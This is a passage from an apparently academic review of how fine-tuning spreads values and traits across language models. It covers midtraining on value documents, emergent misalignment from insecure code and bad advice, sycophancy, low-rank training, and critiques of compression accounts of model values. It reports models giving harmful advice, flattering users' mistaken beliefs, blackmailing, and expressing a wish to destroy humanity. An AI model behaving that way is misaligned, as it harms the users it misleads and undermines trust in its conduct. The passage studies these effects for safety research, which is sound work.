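| Gemma-4-12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Fewer demonstrations helped here, but only because the models kept more of what they had learned from the documents. They used the undemonstrated rules at or near their highest rate when they had seen no demonstrations. The solutions probably weakened those rules by making Python 4 look like ordinary Python with four changes, which is a simpler rule than the full language. If a developer demonstrates only some of the values in a spec, the others may weaken in the same way.

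The experiment with trading crews gave a milder result. The demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven rules, and midtraining raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller Gemma model's rate from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions, so part of the apparent transfer from description to behaviour had depended on demonstrations in the documents.

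### Knowing a value and acting on it

A model may describe a value without acting on it. Google DeepMind's midtrained models could name the traits in their training documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. In the trading experiment, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, even after the 164 conflicting assignments had made it choose profit. Asking a model what it values is therefore a poor test of whether it acts on those values.

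In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, models that remembered more of the constitution generally blackmailed less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the models had not fully adopted the character the documents described.

The tests in unfamiliar situations are better evidence of a structured representation of values, though a model that had learned a collection of separate habits might also pass them. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues directly measured internal structure, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why their methods work.

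Liu and colleagues' method for predicting how training on one value shifts others could help fill this gap. For each value, they took the difference between a model's average internal activity on responses that support the value and its average activity on responses that oppose it. This difference gives a direction that represents the value. The pattern of similarities between these directions was much the same in different models, with an average correlation of 0.84. For models trained on several values at once, the similarity of the directions correlated with how well the models resisted adversarial prompts.

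In the cheese experiment, this method could show whether the affordability documents bring a model's representation of the cheese preferences closer to its representation of affordability. If they do, and the American documents do not, that would be evidence that midtraining ties the separate preferences to a shared value.

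## Unsafe and sycophantic traits under low-rank training and weight decay

Brazilek and Tidmarsh left open whether low-rank training helps a model learn a general trait. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested low-rank training and weight decay more directly, on models that learned to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic. Models that learned one of these traits on one topic usually showed it on other topics too, and neither low-rank training nor weight decay changed this much.

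### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests. The code in the answers had security flaws that the text didn't mention. Afterwards the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The harmful answers ranged from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. This was the original case of emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites harmful answer rates of roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1, but only 4.7% for an open Qwen model.

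*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that insecure code did not have this effect when the training data explained that the code was for teaching. Later researchers produced emergent misalignment with bad advice on subjects such as health and money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), good advice on the same subjects did not cause it.

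Harmful behavior may spread beyond the training topic because the general rule is shorter to describe than the narrow one. "Give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", and both fit a dataset of harmful medical advice equally well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models reach the general solution more easily than the narrow one. If a preference for simple solutions causes the spread, we might expect stronger regularization to widen it. A developer might instead hope that limiting the change to a model would confine the damage to one topic.

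### Five models and two traits

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models and one model each from the Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families, all with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the unsafe trait, they trained each model on bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports. In one example, a beginner asks which skateboarding tricks to try first, and the answer recommends jumping down large flights of stairs without protective gear. They tested each model on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social advice.

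For sycophancy, the training data were legal or medical conversations in which the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken belief. The tests covered those subjects plus finance, security and sports. Another language model judged every answer, and the rate for each subject is the share of answers that showed the trait.

The standard run used each of 2,048 training examples once. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on all five models. On Qwen2.5-14B, they also compared full training with low-rank training at ranks from 1 to 256, and varied weight decay from 0 to 0.1 and the training set from 2,048 to 6,144 examples.

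### A line that links two subjects

A model can show less of a trait on a new subject for two reasons. It may have learned the trait weakly everywhere, or it may have learned it well but confined it to the training subject. To separate these, Mukherjee and colleagues plotted the rate on the new subject against the rate on the training subject. The points fell close to a straight line after they converted each rate to its probit. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The relation is

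probit of the rate on the new subject ≈ α + β × probit of the rate on the training subject,

where α is the intercept and β the slope.

Suppose the intercept is zero and a model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions. The probit of 90% is 1.28. With a slope of 0.63, the probit for home repairs is 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.81, or a rate of 79%. With a slope of 0.37, it is 0.47, or a rate of 68%.

| Rate on the training subject | New subject, slope 0.63 | New subject, slope 0.50 | New subject, slope 0.37 |
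| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| 70% | 63% | 60% | 58% |
| 10% | 21% | 26% | 32% |

Lower rows correspond to learning the trait less well, and the columns differ in how far the trait spreads at the same level of learning. The last row shows that a shallower slope does not always mean less transfer. If the intercept stays at zero, a shallower slope raises the rate on the new subject whenever the rate on the training subject is below 50%. Real lines have different intercepts, so comparing training methods requires both the rates and the slopes.

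When training changed all of a model's layers, one line described all five models fairly well. For bad medical advice and home repairs, it explained 97% of the variation in probits. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's rates from a line fitted to the other four, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. Some predictions were far off, especially for OLMo. When they trained it on extreme sports and tested it on medicine, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

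The judge's safety instructions were written for this study and were much stricter about advice than those of Betley and colleagues. On 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, the judge classified 25.4% as unsafe under the new instructions and only 4.3% as misaligned under the older ones. The straight-line pattern appeared with both, but most of the unsafe answers were bad advice rather than the more sinister statements that emergent misalignment is known for.

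The unsafe-advice tests also changed the subject but not the task, since all of them asked for advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied both. They trained each model on harmful answers in one of 12 combinations of three subjects and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), then tested it on the others. Misalignment usually spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. Mukherjee and colleagues may therefore have measured an easier kind of transfer than, say, from giving advice to summarizing a document.

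### Rank, weight decay and the number of examples

Low-rank training hardly changed the spread of unsafe advice. For Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice, the slopes under low-rank and full training differed by at most 0.13 across the five new subjects. The largest difference between weight-decay settings was also 0.13. In the worked example, lowering the slope from 0.63 to 0.50 would reduce the rate on the new subject from 79% to 74%. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that these methods generally reduce transfer only by making the model learn less of the trait.

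Neither test put the model under much pressure to find a compact solution. Even a rank-1 change has millions of trainable parameters, which may well be enough to learn both to give bad medical advice and to limit it to medical questions. Weight decay had little time to act, because the standard run took only 128 steps of 16 examples each. At a learning rate of 0.0001, even the strongest setting would shrink a weight by no more than about 0.13% over the run. In the arithmetic networks, weight decay acted for thousands of steps. Under full fine-tuning, weight decay also pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their original values, so it does not specifically penalize the changes that fine-tuning makes.

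The appendix on training-set size has a similar limitation. Mukherjee and colleagues compared runs with 2,048, 4,096, 5,723 and 6,144 examples of bad medical advice. Straight lines fitted well for all five new subjects, but the largest set was only three times the size of the smallest, which was already plenty for this purpose.

Paulo and colleagues tested much smaller datasets. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which roughly 45% of its answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. A random 5% of the examples, or about 300, produced a slightly higher rate. A 1% sample produced little misalignment, but its 59 examples provided only about four training steps. When they repeated the examples to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1% produced almost none.

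So the trait spread just as far with a twentieth of the data, though this does not show that having fewer examples helped. The choice of examples mattered much more than the number. Different selections of 5% gave misalignment rates between 20% and 60%. The most influential answers tended to be confident and plainly wrong, such as telling a would-be interior designer to skip all courses and watch renovation programmes. Among the least influential was a suggestion that an experienced engineer take a beginners' course, which could just be poor advice. But these qualities explained only part of the difference, and the most influential examples differed between models.

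Mixing in good answers weakens the effect. According to Drake and Eberstadt, GPT-4o became broadly misaligned in earlier experiments only when about 25% of the answers in health data, or 75% in code data, were bad. Good answers are evidence against a harmful trait, unlike the ambiguous trading assignments, where replacing 2% was enough to change the model's motive.

### A case where low rank widened the spread

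Drake and Eberstadt found a clear effect of rank when they returned to insecure code and trained Qwen2.5-32B on it in several runs. With rank-32 training, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when training could change every weight freely. Across four ranks from 1 to 64, misalignment among coherent answers in ordinary prose fell from 15.8% to 3.1% as the rank rose, while the model wrote insecure code more often.

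Their explanation resembles the argument from scarcity, except that the compact solution is harmful. A low-rank change may have too little capacity to add a mechanism that only writes insecure code. Training then strengthens a general tendency toward bad behaviour that the model acquired in pretraining, because doing so takes little capacity and makes insecure code more likely. With more capacity, training can build the narrow mechanism without strengthening the general tendency.

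The evidence for this account is mixed. Models from the same family with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters showed little misalignment at any rank. The higher-rank runs had also learned the training data better, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to rank and the amount of learning together. Those two factors cannot fully explain it, because full training ended with a higher training error than rank-32 training but caused less misalignment.

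They also tried penalizing the distance between the new weights and the original ones, which limits the change more directly than ordinary weight decay. As they strengthened the penalty, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, but broad misalignment never rose above 1.1%. Making the change small did not have the same effect as making it low-rank.

Training the same 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment with both methods, about 22% under full training and 25% to 28% under low-rank training. This fits the small effect of rank that Mukherjee and colleagues found for medical advice. Rank may matter mainly when the training examples are only distantly related to the general trait, as with code that has an unmentioned flaw.

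### Training only the last layers

Mukherjee and colleagues had more success when they chose which part of the network could change. They trained only three consecutive layers at a time, moving this block from the start of the network to the end. The slopes of 0.63 and 0.37 in the worked example come from training the first and last three layers, respectively, on medicine and testing on home repairs. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice by a median of 0.28 compared with training the whole model.

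Because slopes alone can mislead, Mukherjee and colleagues also paired runs that had trained the first three layers with runs that had trained the last three, matching them on their rate on the training subject. Across all 1,450 comparisons on new subjects, the median advantage of training the last layers was only about two percentage points. It was 28 points when both models had learned the trait well, with rates of at least 50% on the training subject.

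Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy spread almost completely to other subjects, whichever layers they trained. The slopes were close to 1, so a model that flattered users about legal questions did so about as often when the subject was finance or sport. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily. This may be because agreeing with the user requires no knowledge of the subject, whereas giving dangerous advice about home repairs requires some idea of what is dangerous.

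Nobody knows why training the last layers confines unsafe advice. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the network's internal activity had the strongest effect in the middle layers, which is evidence against the general trait sitting in the early layers. The pattern also appears with harmless training. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training the later layers again gave shallower slopes on other kinds of text and other languages. A developer who used this method to contain a bad trait might therefore confine good ones too.

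Some other methods restrict behaviour instead of weights. Paulo and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who kept misalignment narrow by penalizing differences between the new model's predictions and the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues compared methods and found that none fully preserved the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one. Such penalties specify where the model should stay the same, so they add information about the intended rule and not just pressure to be simple.

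### What the original model contributes

Zhang and colleagues looked for ways to teach a model risky financial advice without causing broader misalignment. The conference version of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports testing 29 schedules for varying the learning rate. None combined a similar or lower training error with clearly better behaviour elsewhere. In most of the models and datasets they examined, broad misalignment grew as the training error fell, much as the rates moved together along the lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

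The damage was uneven, and the original model partly determined where it appeared. Zhang and colleagues scored how fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and the base model answered hundreds of questions. Questions that the base model answered more harmfully tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of about 0.3. The instruction-tuned model's internal activity while reading a question, before any harmful training, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. The dataset also mattered, since fine-tuning the same model on different datasets produced different patterns.

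Some of the damage may also be ordinary forgetting. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers from a chemistry forum and found that even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. Since the upvoted answers presumably did not teach a harmful trait, further training of any kind may weaken the model's earlier safety training. The behavior that then appears would depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

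### Recovery after 40 examples

A few good examples might be enough to remove a bad trait that spread from a few bad ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, initially saw an even faster recovery. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned when training on risky advice resumed.

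Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the recovered model again. The model may have linked safe behaviour to long answers, much as reward models learn to prefer longer ones, but the study did not test this explanation. The researchers saw similar trends with medical advice but studied only one model.

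Recovery itself seems real. Askin and colleagues trained models that had learned harmful answers on good answers from a single combination of subject and task. Almost any combination reduced misalignment on a broad set of questions to near zero, even when it differed from the combination that had caused the misalignment. But each combination contained 4,100 training prompts, so this result does not show that a few dozen examples are enough. An experiment on how quickly models acquire a good trait from scarce data would need the same control for length.

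### A harmful trait with a simple structure

Emergent misalignment meets some of the criteria for a structured representation of values. It transfers to subjects absent from the training data and depends partly on a shared internal component. When Drake and Eberstadt removed a single direction from the internal activity of a model trained on bad medical advice, broad misalignment fell from 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction made no difference, and neither did removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code, so the two datasets appear to produce somewhat different forms of the trait.

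Suppressing such a direction during training can increase misalignment once the suppression is removed. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the direction throughout training on bad medical advice, then tested it without steering, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model from 24% to 50%. They think that training compensated for the steering by pushing the weights further toward the trait.

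The models in these experiments learned broad traits from narrow data even though their training examples, capacity and weight changes were not unusually limited, so broad transfer does not require the extra pressure proposed in the argument from scarcity. Broad transfer is also not valuable in itself, because a method that helps a model extend kindness to new situations might extend a mistake in its training data just as far.

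However, all of these models had already been pretrained and had presumably learned what harmful advice and flattery look like. Fine-tuning could reuse that knowledge, so the results on rank and weight decay do not show what similar pressure would do while a model is first forming its concepts. Askin and colleagues came a little closer to testing this by pretraining a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, where one of two possible answers to each problem stood in for misaligned behaviour. Raising the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining made the behaviour spread more widely after narrow fine-tuning on a hard task. But they changed the content of pretraining and left open how the result would depend on the model's size or on regularization.

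## Claims that compression fixes a language model's values

Language models form their concepts during pretraining on far more text than they can store, so compression might shape their values at that stage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that it does. They surveyed 106 language models, concluded that the models' values cluster tightly outside the human range, and attributed the clustering to the limited number of bits a model can hold. In this account, capacity is scarce relative to the amount of text. The survey shows that models answer differently from people, but storage limits explain the pattern poorly.

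### A survey of 106 models

Zhang and colleagues took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which about 95,000 people answered between 2017 and 2022. They put each question to 23 closed and 83 open models against 625 backgrounds. The backgrounds combined four kinds of circumstance (economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each at five levels. Each model gave 151,250 answers.

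They converted the answers into scores on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, benevolence, tradition and security. For example, on a question about the importance of friends, "very important" scores 1, "rather important" scores 0.66, and "not at all important" scores 0. Each value's score is the average over the questions that measure it.

Five language models decided by majority vote which values each question measures. All five assigned the question about friends to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence seems to fit at least as well, since in Schwartz's theory it concerns the welfare of people close to you. The same labels apply to people and models, so a doubtful label would not by itself create a gap between them, but it makes the gap harder to interpret.

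Zhang and colleagues represent each person as a point in a ten-dimensional space and each model as 625 points, one for each background. Most models were further from even the closest country than the two most different national populations were from each other (0.484). About 92% of the squared distance came from the difference in averages. Of the 12 closed models listed individually, nine most resembled the rarest of five human types, which covers 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Six of those nine are OpenAI models.

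The evidence that models are unusually concentrated is weaker. In the full ten dimensions, only 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the least varied national population. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets variation among many people against variation in one model across many situations. A single person who answered the survey in 625 imagined situations would presumably also vary less than a whole country.

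To compare models, Zhang and colleagues use a different measure, dispersion. They flatten the ten dimensions into a two-dimensional map with a method called UMAP, then measure the size of an ellipse drawn around each model's cloud of points. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together and does not reliably preserve the size of a cluster, so small differences in dispersion may mean little.

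### How much a model can store

Zhang and colleagues explain the clustering by a model's limited storage capacity, using a figure of 3.64 bits per parameter. They argue that once the training text far exceeds this capacity, the model has to discard particulars and keep general regularities, including ways of weighing and judging things that appear in its answers as values. They call the result a "deterministic byproduct" of compression.

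The figure comes from Morris and colleagues, who measured it by training small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits. Random tokens have no pattern to generalize from, so a model can predict a sequence only by storing it. As the dataset grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

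For a model with eight billion parameters, that rate gives a capacity of 3.6 gigabytes. The rate depends on the method. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about two bits per parameter, which would give 2 gigabytes, and the lower rate that Song and Ye measured would give about 0.8 gigabytes. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

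All these capacities are far smaller than the training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes by their estimate. That is some 1,900 times what the model could store at the highest capacity estimate. Much of the text is predictable, so it contains less information than its size on disk suggests, but presumably still far too much to memorize. The first step of the explanation therefore holds for any current language model.

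### Why storage limits do not explain the clustering

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models have denser values. But if storage pressure produced uniform values, the smallest models should have the most uniform ones, because a larger model trained on the same text is under less pressure to compress. A model with 80 billion parameters could store 36 gigabytes, so the 7 terabytes would be 190 times its capacity instead of 1,900 times. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues on real text, models with more parameters memorized individual passages more, and models trained on more data memorized them less. Similarly, among the small transformers trained on many tasks, the narrower networks generalized from fewer tasks.

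The published dispersions don't show a consistent effect of size. Six pairs of models from the same family allow a rough comparison, assuming that OpenAI's "mini" models are the smaller ones.

| Smaller model | Dispersion | Larger model | Dispersion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.210 | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.169 | Qwen3-8B | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.067 | Llama 3-8B | 0.075 |
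| Hunyuan-4B | 0.106 | Hunyuan-7B | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.095 | GPT-4o | 0.116 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.065 | GPT-4.1 | 0.080 |

Only the Qwen models fit the claim. The old GPT-3.5-turbo has a dispersion of 0.099, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the survey, has the highest, at 0.480. Closed models, which Zhang and colleagues describe as larger and more capable, have an average dispersion of 0.159, compared with 0.110 for open ones. However, the 12 dispersions they list for closed models average about 0.19, and the published 0.159 matches the average without Claude Opus 4.6.

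They reply that the open models have not settled on a shared set of values, citing distances from the human average that range from 0.410 to 1.146. The closed models' distances vary more, from 0.536 to 1.505. Closed models do resemble the same human type more often, but that is agreement between models, and the storage argument is meant to explain why each model's own answers cluster.

Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, is a better candidate for the cause of the concentration. When Zhang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Bloom-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, the tuned versions had visibly tighter clouds. Tuning does not change the number of parameters, so the storage limit stays the same. On the two-dimensional map, tuning moved the centre for Llama 3.1-8B further from the human centre, from 1.7 to 7.7 units away, but moved the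 centre for Qwen3-4B closer, from 6.4 to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues also call the concentration a direct result of current alignment practices.

Part of this narrowing may occur because tuning teaches the model to answer questions. A base model often continues a prompt instead of answering it, which may be enough to make its survey responses vary. Tuning would then reduce that variation even if it taught the model no opinions.

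The argument also has a gap, because compressing text does not require a model to adopt one set of opinions. Suppose 60% of the texts about a policy support it and 40% oppose it. A model that assigns these probabilities needs 0.97 bits on average to encode which side a text takes. A model that assigns 99% to support needs 2.67 bits. Good compression therefore preserves the disagreement, along with whatever helps predict who holds which view.

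Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* distinguishes the two stages of training by their goals. Lossy compression keeps the information that serves a goal and discards the rest, as an MP3 file discards sounds that people cannot hear. In pretraining, the goal is to predict text, which requires preserving the disagreement among people. Training on human preferences changes the goal to producing responses that people like, and so changes which information is worth keeping. If 60% of raters prefer a supportive answer, a model earns the most approval by always giving one, and reproducing the raters' disagreement would lower its approval.

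Successive generations of models of similar size, such as Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, have increasingly dense clouds, which does fit the storage account because later generations usually train on more text. But developers also changed their alignment methods between generations. Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression with separate terms for parameter count and instruction tuning, but it predicts each value's average score, not its dispersion. A direct test would be to train base models of several sizes on the same text, and models of one size on different amounts of text, then survey them all before any tuning.

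### Narrow values and structured values

Even if compression made a model's answers uniform, uniform answers are not the same as a structured representation of values. Suppose three models rate the importance of saving money from 0 to 1 as the economic pressure described in the prompt increases (these ratings are invented).

| Model | No pressure | Slight | Moderate | High | Extreme | Standard deviation |
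| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Orderly | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Erratic | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.14 |

The constant model has the most settled values by a measure of spread, and the other two models are indistinguishable. Yet only the orderly model seems to apply a principle to the circumstances. The constant model resembles the artificial languages that ended up with a few words for everything. Claude Opus 4.6 might have a high dispersion because it responds more to the situation or because it is inconsistent, and we can't tell which from the dispersion alone.

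Zhang and colleagues found better evidence of structure when they fitted curves to how each value changed as pressure increased. With the effect of written reasoning included, the curves explained 60% of the variation on average. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. This suggests that much of the variation is systematic, though a systematic response to a prompt could still be undesirable.

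Their attempts to change models' values also count against the idea that compression has fixed those values. They tested two small models on all ten values and judged that a prompt alone was enough to shift 12 of the 20 combinations of model and value. They had expected another five to require fine-tuning, but on a second dataset prompts were enough for four of those.

Consistency between choices is closer to what structure requires. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility, or numerical value, to each outcome. In their model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

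probability of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this formula better. They were also less likely to prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Such cycles would occur in a quarter of triples if every choice were random, but in the largest models they occurred in less than 1%. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping pretraining data.

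These results link scale to consistency, but they don't show that a storage limit causes that consistency. Mazeika and colleagues ranked models mainly by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores tend to be larger, and they have often trained on more text and received more elaborate tuning. The comparison doesn't isolate the ratio of data to capacity. If a storage limit did cause consistency, a larger model trained on the same data should be less consistent, because it has more capacity.

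A consistent ranking takes fewer bits to describe than a list of choices, but the description can still be long. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so listing every choice takes 124,750 bits. A complete ranking takes log₂ 500!, or about 3,770 bits, which is 33 times shorter. But it still gives every outcome its own place, and it doesn't determine where a 501st would go. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear readouts on the models' internal activity, and in larger models these predicted choices nearly as well as the separately fitted utilities did. This is better evidence of compression, because the models seem to represent how good an outcome is in a form shared across outcomes.

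Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the same collection and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. To invent an example, a vaccine's protection might range from negligible to complete. They compared every version in 100 such sets with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times. A model should prefer a more effective vaccine to a given alternative at least as often as it prefers a less effective one.

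| Model | Ladders in the right order, without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was not the most consistent, and letting a model reason before answering improved consistency more than making it larger. The test is strict, since a single changed answer out of 20 can break the order, but a model that always chooses the vaccine passes even if it ignores the degree of protection. Ajayi and colleagues kept only ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, put in the intended order, so unclear wording is probably not the main cause of the failures. The effect of reasoning suggests that some of the consistency arises while a model works out an answer, rather than being stored in its weights.

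The preferences a model consistently expresses may also have little influence on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that a single ranking predicted 94.4% of held-out choices in seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if they won. Blind judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

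The judges could detect differences in effort. When the prompt urged the model to do well, they preferred the result 76.8% of the time. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, they preferred the result to work done with no stated prize only 40.5% of the time. A broad aversion to harm therefore affected the models' work, while their detailed rankings of countries, religions and policies did not. The aversion is the better candidate for a general value, although safety training may have taught it directly.

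Numerical judgments are less consistent than choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result is more relevant to value learning than to the models' own values. A system that inferred a person's utilities this way would start from contradictory judgments.

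### The pull of the larger dataset

Another argument from compression concerns a model's values after fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that models show "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, because the pretraining dataset is so much larger than the one used for alignment.

Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses several datasets at once. Let *D*₁ be a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, and *D*₂ a small one, such as the alignment data. Now add a little new data, much less than *D*₂. The model compresses both of the original datasets less well, but

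rate of worsening on *D*₂ ≈ *k* × rate of worsening on *D*₁, where *k* = size of *D*₁ / size of *D*₂.

The relation holds up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Suppose the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, and some further training raises the model's loss on the pretraining data by 0.001 bits per token. Ignoring the constant, its loss on the alignment data would rise by about 1 bit per token.

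The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires a particular statistical distribution of responses within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also assumes that the model learns all the data together. In practice, alignment data come after pretraining, and more recent data can have a disproportionate effect. A few thousand demonstrations can change a model trained on trillions of tokens, but they would hardly do so if the order made no difference.

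To look for resistance in real models, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a snapshot after each third of training. They then trained earlier snapshots on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. Training later snapshots on the outputs of earlier ones produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 going from the last snapshot to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. On safety data the gap was often much smaller, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 in one comparison with Llama 2-13B. The two directions used different text, so the outputs of earlier snapshots may just have been easier to predict.

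Their other main experiment bears more directly on the amount of data. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama 2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The good and bad examples were positive and negative film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster, and ended up worse after training on the bad ones. In every case the decline was steep at first and then slowed. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

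Ji and colleagues interpret the steep drop as a return to pretraining and the slower decline as resistance to moving beyond it. But the bad examples taught the models to write negative reviews and unsafe answers, and a larger model may learn them faster. The scores measured how positive or safe the outputs were, not how closely they resembled those of the original model. Training on material that is neither good nor bad would distinguish the two explanations better, because the models should then return to their original behaviour only if there is a pull toward pretraining.

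If elasticity is real, a network with limited capacity would give priority to regularities in the larger dataset, so the pressure to compress would work against a small set of demonstrations of values instead of turning it into a general principle. Collecting more demonstrations might not help much, since the models trained on the most good examples declined the most in these experiments.

This account is also hard to reconcile with the claim that compression makes values uniform. If pretraining preserves a wide range of opinions and tuning narrows them, a model that drifts back toward pretraining should give more varied answers to a values survey. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues tested this, though they would only have needed to survey a tuned model again after unrelated training.

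The theorem assumes that the large and small datasets share nothing, which is probably too pessimistic for values. Pretraining text contains much about honesty and kindness, so a small dataset that draws on those patterns may have less to overcome. If midtraining on a Model Spec makes good behaviour more durable, the volume of data is unlikely to be the reason, since the documents amounted to only about 0.0003% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus.
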